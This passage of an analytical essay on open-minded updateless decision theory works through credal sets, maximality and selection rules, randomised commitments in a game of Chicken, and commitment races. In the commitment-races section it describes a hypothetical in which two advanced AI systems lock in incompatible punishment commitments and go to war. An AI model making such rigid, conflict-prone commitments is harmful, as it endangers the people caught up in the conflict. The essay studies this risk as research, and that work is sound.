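The rule can't always prevent a loss. With the contract and a range of 0.12 to 0.30, daring is worth between −1.15 and −2.95 and swerving is worth −1.10. Both are worse than swerving without the contract, which Alice can no longer do. Petersen attributes losses like this to unawareness rather than to gaps in the agent's preferences, since an agent with complete preferences can suffer them too. Alice should swerve, since that is the better of her remaining options.

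In the example with A and B, the agent has to keep A even though it can't compare A with the alternative. This is a case of trammelling, and Petersen proves some limits on trammelling.

- If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, its choice among the outcomes that were permissible at the start remains arbitrary.
- If the agent discovers new outcomes, its choice remains arbitrary whenever the available outcomes are mutually incomparable and no outcome dominates any of them. This result assumes that its preferences are transitive.
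- If comparability is also transitive, the outcomes divide into classes, with every outcome comparable to those in its own class and to no others. There are then at least as many outcomes among which the agent's choice is sure to remain arbitrary as there are classes.

The last result holds because the best outcome in each class is no worse than anything else in that class, and the agent can't compare it with anything outside the class. So the agent never has to reject it for something it gave up earlier.

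Alice's preferences don't satisfy the condition for that result, because comparability isn't transitive for her. She can compare a certain crash, worth −10 under every prior, with both daring and swerving, since it is worse than either, but she can't compare daring with swerving. This will be common with credal sets, because some options are bad enough to be worse than nearly everything else. The result for mutually incomparable outcomes doesn't need comparability to be transitive, and preference itself is transitive when it requires higher expected utility under every prior.

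The theorems also leave out chance nodes, points where chance rather than the agent determines what happens next. Alice's game begins with one, since chance decides which type of predictor she meets. Petersen suspects that including chance nodes would not meaningfully change the conclusions but leaves that for later work. Like Petersen's other results, the theorems are also limited to precise beliefs. For agents that resolutely follow an earlier plan, Petersen refers readers to Macé and colleagues.

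### Learning which prior is right

An agent may also need to change a prior that contains too much. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards reward anyone whose policy is to choose as an updating agent would. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, because paying would forfeit the lizards' reward, even though the agent can already see that it is not in Lizard World.

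An agent could avoid this by starting with a narrow prior that leaves out Lizard World, but Demski argues that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in. Broad priors tend to give strange worlds some probability, and an updateless agent can keep acting for the sake of those worlds whatever it observes.

In a second example, a predictor asks the agent for $100 every week, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would pay. An updateless agent that accepts this deal once will accept it forever, since repeating it multiplies the gains and the losses equally. Demski expects that many readers would feel foolish about paying by the hundredth week.

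Demski describes a possible remedy called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses policies using its prior updated on what it had observed by an earlier time f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. With a delay of one year, for example, the agent would pay about $5,200 and then stop. The delay lets it stay updateless about recent events while eventually accepting any particular fact. If Alice met the same crazy predictor every week, she would eventually stop crashing into it. But a patient normal predictor could also dare and wait for her to update, if it thought the later gains were worth a year of crashes.

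Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. An imagined critic in the post objects that an agent that updates has an incentive to modify itself to stop updating, and that an updateless agent sacrifices money on Earth only when it has a good reason according to its own prior. Demski knows of no proof that updateless agents would leave their own decision procedure unchanged. Besides, a reason that comes from the prior is good only if the prior deserves trust.

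To show how an agent might come to distrust its prior, Demski imagines an AI that is supposed to act on the human prior. Its designers have narrowed this prior down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂. They can't tell which better represents human beliefs, but the AI will be able to. If P₁ is right, acting on an equal mixture of the two would lead to catastrophe, so the designers would want the AI to learn which candidate is correct and act on it. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, because they are still finding out which prior they ought to endorse.

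This resembles the open-minded step in EA-OMU. Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revisit their commitments if they discover better principles for setting priors, though the researchers aren't certain such principles exist.

### Whether the candidates form a credal set

P₁ and P₂ are probability distributions that the AI can't yet choose between, but they shouldn't be treated as a credal set, because they represent uncertainty about a question that has an answer. In DiGiovanni's account, as summarised in *Cluelessness*, an expected value is imprecise because the evidence and one's principles don't determine an exact value, not because one is unsure which exact value one would endorse after more thought. An agent that expects to find the right prior should therefore keep looking for it, but for an agent with a credal set there may be no single right prior to find.

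The AI might still treat the candidates as a set until it knows the answer. Suppose it can take a cautious or a drastic course, with these expected utilities.

| Course | By P₁ | By P₂ | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Drastic | −1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

An AI that uses the equal mixture has to take the drastic course. If it treats the candidate priors as a credal set, the courses are incomparable and it may take either. Inertia would keep it on whichever course it started on. Once the AI works out that P₁ is right, it can drop P₂, and only the cautious course remains permissible. Until then, the credal set permits the AI to risk a catastrophe by the standards of P₁, but doesn't require it to, as the mixture does. The AI still needs to find out which prior is right, or to have some reason for caution in the meantime.

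Alice's range may be partly of each kind. Further thought about how drivers evolve might show that 0.15 was never a reasonable value, in which case she should remove it. If several values still seem reasonable after all the thinking she can do, she has no further prior to discover.

### A set that contains Lizard World

Suppose an agent faces counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, $100 at stake on one side and $10,000 on the other. On Earth, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than a policy of refusing. In Lizard World, refusing earns $1 million. Let l be the prior probability of Lizard World. Paying is then better than refusing by

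4,950(1 − l) − 1,000,000l

which is positive only if l is below about 0.49%. If the agent's credal set contains every value of l from 0 to 1%, paying is better by $4,950 at one end and worse by about $5,100 at the other. Maximality permits both policies, so one strange world with a probability of at most 1% is enough to make the standard updateless answer optional.

The set can still exclude some policies. Suppose the agent faces two such offers with independent coins, and the lizards reward only those who refuse both. On Earth, paying once is worth $4,950 and paying twice is worth $9,900. Both are worth nothing in Lizard World. Paying twice is therefore better for every l in the set, so the agent can rule out paying once and must either refuse both offers or pay twice.

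That result depends on having only one kind of lizard. There are four policies for the two offers: pay both times, pay only the first time, pay only the second time, or never pay. Suppose each policy has its own strange world that pays $1 million to anyone who follows exactly that policy, and for each of these worlds the credal set includes a prior that gives it a probability of 1% and Earth 99%. Under each prior, the reward adds $10,000 to the expected value of the policy it rewards. Paying both times without a reward is worth only $9,801, so each policy is best under one of the priors, and the set excludes none of them.

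A single prior that divided the 1% equally among the four worlds would instead make paying both times best, because each policy would gain $2,500 and the rewards would cancel out. An agent with a credal set can't assume that strange worlds cancel out, because some members of the set assign one of them a higher probability than the others.

If the set is so wide that every policy is permissible, an agent that uses inertia will keep its policy after any discovery that leaves it that wide, just as a closed-minded agent would. DiGiovanni argues that unawareness calls for very imprecise beliefs about what is best for the whole cosmos. If that is right, an agent that uses inertia and cares about the whole cosmos could be open-minded about its prior and still almost never revise its commitments.

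The agent can avoid this only if it has grounds for a narrower set. Demski concedes that reality doesn't forbid Lizard Worlds, but asks whether a fair prior could limit the influence of worlds that make large demands on what an agent does elsewhere. In the example with one offer and one kind of lizard, paying becomes mandatory again if every member of the set gives Lizard World a probability below 0.49%. The agent can't rule out higher probabilities by observing that it is on Earth, because an updateless agent doesn't use observations in this way, so it has to decide that they should never have been in the set.

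## When other agents predict the commitment

A commitment to dd helps Alice only if a normal predictor expects her to dare and gives way. How strongly it must expect this depends on its payoffs. Assume that they mirror Alice's, so that the predictor gets 0 if it alone dares, −1 if it alone swerves and −10 in a crash. Let q be the chance that Alice dares after the predictor has dared, and suppose she always dares after it has swerved. A normal predictor then expects −10q from daring and −1 from swerving, so it swerves if q is above 1/10. The value of q is 1 under dd and 0 under ds. The mirrored payoffs and the calculations for Alice below are new.

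### What the predictor can read

In the published Chicken game, the predictor foresees Alice's whole policy. Suppose instead that it knows her credal set and knows that maximality permits both dd and ds, but cannot find out which she picked. It then has no obvious way to assign a value to q. If it allows every value from 0 to 1, its expected payoff from daring could be anything from −10 to 0. Daring and swerving are then incomparable for the predictor, so it has to pick between them, as Alice did between dd and ds.

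The normal predictor's move no longer depends on Alice's policy. If normal predictors swerve, dd and ds do equally well against them. If normal predictors dare, ds does better by 9, as it does against a crazy predictor. So ds is better under every prior in her range, and maximality excludes dd. A normal predictor that follows this reasoning will dare, and Alice will get −1. Maximality allows her to pick dd only if the predictor has a good chance of detecting which policy she picks.

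A second-stage rule makes Alice's commitment easier to predict. A predictor that knows her credal set and knows that she uses the midpoint rule can infer that she will dare. If she picks freely, the predictor has to find a record of the pick or simulate whatever process produced it. *Open-minded updatelessness* makes a similar point about revision: other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate than an open-minded one, which would make the closed-minded policy a more effective commitment.

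Alice may also not know whether anyone is reading her. Economists usually model commitment with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out that the follower in these games always sees the commitment, whereas an agent that others can simulate does not know whether they have. Suppose a normal predictor reads Alice with some fixed probability and dares if it hasn't read her. Even at p(C) = 0.02, the value most favourable to daring, dd is better than ds only if the probability of being read is above about 92%. Below that, ds dominates dd.

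### Committing to a probability

Alice only needs q to be above 1/10 to deter a normal predictor, so she does not have to make a crash certain. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer 2016) gives a similar example. A leader who commits to one act gets 2. If she instead commits to taking that act 51% of the time and a more profitable one 49% of the time, the follower's best response is still the one she wants, and she gets 2.49 on average.

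If Alice sets q just above 1/10, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0. Against a crazy predictor, she crashes about one time in ten and swerves otherwise, so her average payoff is about −1.9. The policy's expected payoff is therefore about −1.9p(C).

| Alice's policy | p(C) = 0.02 | p(C) = 0.15 | p(C) = 0.30 | p(C) = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dd | −0.20 | −1.50 | −3.00 | −7.00 |
| ds | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
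| Fair coin, predictor foresees the result | −0.60 | −1.25 | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| Fair coin, predictor knows only the odds | −0.11 | −0.83 | −1.65 | −3.85 |
| q just above 1/10, predictor knows only the odds | −0.04 | −0.29 | −0.57 | −1.33 |

Over Alice's original range of 0.02 to 0.15, this policy is better than both dd and ds under every prior, so she no longer has to pick between them or find a second-stage rule. Earlier, randomising only added to her permissible policies, because the predictor foresaw how the coin would land. Randomising now benefits her because the predictor responds to the probability itself.

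The two fair coins in the table differ only in when Alice tosses them. If she tosses before the predictor reads her, it finds either dd or ds. If she tosses after it has moved, it can only respond to the odds. Conitzer draws the general distinction between committing to a randomised strategy and randomising over which act to commit to. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. If a player sends a robot that chooses each move with probability one third, an opponent who learns those probabilities gains nothing. If the player instead chooses at random among three robots that each make only one move, an opponent who inspects the chosen robot wins every game.

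An agent that picks arbitrarily from its permissible policies might therefore do better by delaying its choice. It would show others a procedure with known odds, let them respond, and then use it. An updateless agent can do this because it will carry out the result even if that means a crash.

No value of q is best if a normal predictor dares when indifferent. Any q above 1/10 deters it, but a slightly smaller q would still deter it and be better for Alice against the crazy type, so every candidate is dominated by another. If her device can set q only in steps of 0.01, then 0.11 is better than every other setting under every prior in her range.

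The indeterminacy returns if crazy predictors might be common. If p(C) ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, dd is worse than ds throughout, but randomising with q just above 1/10 is better than ds only when p(C) is below about 0.53. The second-stage rules again give different answers. Γ-maximin selects ds, because its worst case is −1 and the randomised policy's is −1.33, while the midpoint rule and minimax regret (comparing priors) select the randomised policy. So randomising removes the need for a selection rule for some credal sets but not all.

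### When others cannot check the odds

Alice's best commitment is fragile because it leaves a normal predictor almost indifferent. At q = 0.11, a normal predictor that dares expects −1.1 instead of −1. If it dares anyway, through spite or carelessness, it loses only 0.1 but lowers Alice's payoff from 0 to −1.99. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in almost all finite games of this kind, the leader's best commitment either involves no randomising or is unstable, meaning that the follower has another best reply that hurts the leader.

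A predictor that can only estimate q causes a similar problem. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study followers who see a limited number of the leader's acts and respond to the observed frequencies. They prove that in most games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, even slight uncertainty of this kind spoils the best randomised commitment. They propose moving the probabilities some way from the point where the follower is indifferent. As the number of observations grows, the leader can approach the payoff she would get if the follower knew her exact probabilities.

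Suppose a normal predictor runs Alice's program 25 times and dares in every run. In the real game, it swerves only if she dared in at least three of those runs.

| q | Chance that a normal predictor dares | Expected utility at p(C) = 0.02 | Expected utility at p(C) = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 47% | −0.96 | −1.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.9% | −0.11 | −0.58 |

With q at 0.11, the randomised policy is no longer clearly better than ds. With q at 0.30, it again dominates both ds and dd. This larger value leaves a wide safety margin, which also protects Alice if she has misjudged the predictor's payoffs. For example, if the predictor lost 5 in a crash instead of 10, it would dare unless q were above 1/5.

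The benefit of randomising also depends on how the predictor uses its simulations. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs three simulations and goes by what the majority do. Randomising there gains only eight cents on top of a million dollars. Suppose the normal predictor in Alice's game swerves if at least two of three simulated Alices dare. Daring 99.5% of the time is then better than dd under every prior in her original range, but by at most 0.006, and it is still incomparable with ds. Randomising solves her problem only if the predictor responds to a modest chance of a crash.

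Alice might instead be unable to prove that she randomises at all. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies commitments where the other side can tell some courses of action apart but not others. Suppose the predictor can recognise a program that always dares, but can't tell apart the programs that sometimes swerve. Its reply to those programs can't depend on q, so Alice does best within that group by making q as small as possible. The predictor expects this and dares. Claiming to have set q at 0.11 therefore doesn't help her, and she is back to choosing between dd and ds. The paper shows that making an agent slightly harder to observe can greatly reduce its payoff, although in its simulations a little observability gave most of the benefit of full observability.

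The predictor also needs a reason to make a prediction. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, an investor can pay to inspect a program before lending money to its owner. The investor will lend if the program repays honestly at least 83% of the time, so the owner lowers its honesty to about that level. The investor then expects no profit and won't pay for the inspection, so the deal falls through. Their general theorem covers games in which the inspected player sees the other's move first, as Alice does, but it assumes that this player never responds in a way that is worse for both, which excludes crashing. Alice still has a similar problem. Her commitment leaves a normal predictor with −1, which it can get by swerving without predicting, so it has no reason to predict if doing so lowers its payoff. The Chicken game avoids this by assuming that predicting doesn't lower the predictor's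 payoff.

### Commitment races

So far only Alice could commit, but her opponent may want to commit too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how the present incentives arose. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect others to give in. Each therefore gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins, but if both throw theirs out at once, they crash.

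Becoming updateless is part of this race, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. The agent is under pressure to do it early, before it has thought much about the situation. *The Commitment Races problem* imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses a different standard of fairness, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up at war over the difference.

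For Alice, an opponent that has already committed to daring is no different from a crazy one. If the opponent commits first without her knowing, she loses 10 under dd and about 2 on average under the randomised policy with q at 0.11. So randomising also limits the damage from a race, provided others can verify the policy.

### Acting strangely to change a prior

Open-mindedness is meant to help with such races, but in the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo objected that rivals would still race, now to commit to strange strategies that the agent had never considered. When a rival committed to one, the agent would add it to its prior with substantial probability, conclude that it should always have planned to give way, and do so.

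The reply was that such exploitation leaves the agent no worse off than it would be if it were fully aware. Kokotajlo asked why this was any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, where someone learns that an agent gives in to threats and so threatens it. The answer was that rivals would gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start.

That answer works if the strange act changes what Alice is aware of but not the probability she assigns to it. Suppose a normal predictor dares because it expects her to revise her policy. It would have swerved against a driver who was certain to dare, so it isn't the crazy type. The probability p(C) should include only predictors who would dare even against dd. If Alice raises p(C) whenever someone dares, she rewards opportunists and creates the race that Kokotajlo fears. Separating awareness from probability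 is hard because she has to reconstruct what she should have believed before she saw the act. Kokotajlo doubted that an agent can cleanly separate what it learned from observation from what it could have worked out by reasoning alone. According to the reply, nobody knows how to set priors over logical facts, but this is a problem for every decision theory that relies on such priors.

A credal set can make such attacks more or less effective, depending on how the agent selects a policy. Suppose Alice's range for p(C) is 0.02 to 0.05, so that dd is better than ds throughout the range (ignoring randomised policies). A rival then reveals a new kind of predictor that always dares. Alice can say only that its prior probability is between 0 and some upper limit, and she adds that limit to the top of her range.

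| How Alice selects a policy | Upper limit above which she switches to ds |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | 0.05 |
| Midpoint, or minimax regret comparing priors | 0.13 |
| Inertia | None |

Vagueness makes the attack stronger under Γ-maximin, because a rival only has to invent something that Alice can't confidently call unlikely. Under inertia, the attack fails however high the upper limit of her range is, because the lower limit stays at 0.02. To change her choice, a rival would have to give her reason to think that crazy types are common, not just that they might be.

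If Alice picks again after each discovery, the result depends on what the rival can foresee. A rival that foresees her new pick will dare whenever she is going to switch. For a rival that knows only the odds, daring yields 0 if she switches and −10 if she doesn't, so daring is its better option only if she switches more than 90% of the time. If she is equally likely to make either pick, this rival won't dare.

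But inertia doesn't end the race, because it makes Alice harder to move once she has committed and so gives her rivals more reason to commit before she does. If both sides use inertia, have wide credal sets and start out committed to daring, neither may ever find an alternative that is better under every prior. Inertia protects an agent against manipulation, but it can also keep both agents in a conflict they would have avoided with more thought.

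### Whether updatelessness settles conflicts

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logical facts, argues that advanced AI systems probably won't avoid such conflicts by being updateless, as some people expect. An agent that lets its action depend on information can respond better to the world, but it also lets others influence what it does. For example, a driver who swerves whenever the other dares will never crash but will lose every contest, while one who ignores the other's move may win but will crash into anyone who does the same.

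Soto thinks an agent can't escape this trade-off by learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent is relying on its prior again. Thinking about an opponent causes the same problem as watching it, because even a rough idea of what the opponent will do can weaken an agent's resolve. An agent with an optimistic prior may therefore commit to aggression before thinking further, and two such agents will fight. On Soto's view, open-minded updatelessness is a way to explore which partial commitments look safe given what is now known about game theory, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. Soto adds that others dispute this.

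Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they learn it and react as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, but answered that their earlier selves still have to decide which actions should depend on which information. No rule for this works for every prior, so agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

With credal sets, even agents with identical beliefs may clash. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken have the same credal set, and each commits before seeing the other's commitment, expecting the other to read it and respond. If each is equally likely to dare or swerve, they crash a quarter of the time. If they follow the same deterministic rule, they make the same commitment, which is what copies want when they share their winnings but may make these drivers crash. The drivers would need a rule that assigns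 them different roles, such as one based on who arrived first, and both would have to accept it before the game began.

### What a designer would have to specify

An index page, also titled *Open-minded updatelessness* and last edited in May 2026, lists only three posts on the subject. The earliest describes EA-OMU for an agent with a single prior. A designer would have to make at least five further decisions to build an open-minded agent with a credal set.

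| Part of the design | What the designer has to decide | What the proposals provide |
|---|---|---|
| Credal set | Which priors belong to it, and how they treat strange possibilities | *Open-minded updatelessness* takes a single prior as an input and leaves open how to set it |
| Filter | Which policies the set excludes, and whether randomised policies count as options | EA-OMU prescribes the best policy and has no rule for cases where none is best. Clifton and DiGiovanni use maximality, but not for EA-OMU |
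| Selector | Whether to pick freely, apply a second-stage rule or randomise with known odds | Clifton and DiGiovanni leave this to the agent. Demski sketches a bargain among hypotheses |
| Record of the pick | Where the agent stores it, whether copies inherit it and who else can read it | Left blank. DSM requires a memory of past acts and rankings, but not of the pick |
| Rule for revision | What triggers a revision, and what happens if the old policy is still permissible | EA-OMU gives a rule for a single prior. Global-DSM covers newly discovered options |

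New awareness can trigger revision, and so can reflection on how to set priors, as a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* confirms. It is less clear what the agent should do when its rebuilt credal set permits both its old policy and others, and neither trigger determines that choice.

A designer has to make these decisions together. Γ-maximin is easy for others to predict, but it makes an agent with a vague prior easy to intimidate. Inertia protects against that, but others can predict the agent only if they can read the record of which policy it started with. A randomised commitment can make the selector unnecessary for some credal sets, but only if others can verify the odds and cannot predict the result. The designer would therefore have to publish the probability while keeping the source of randomness secret.
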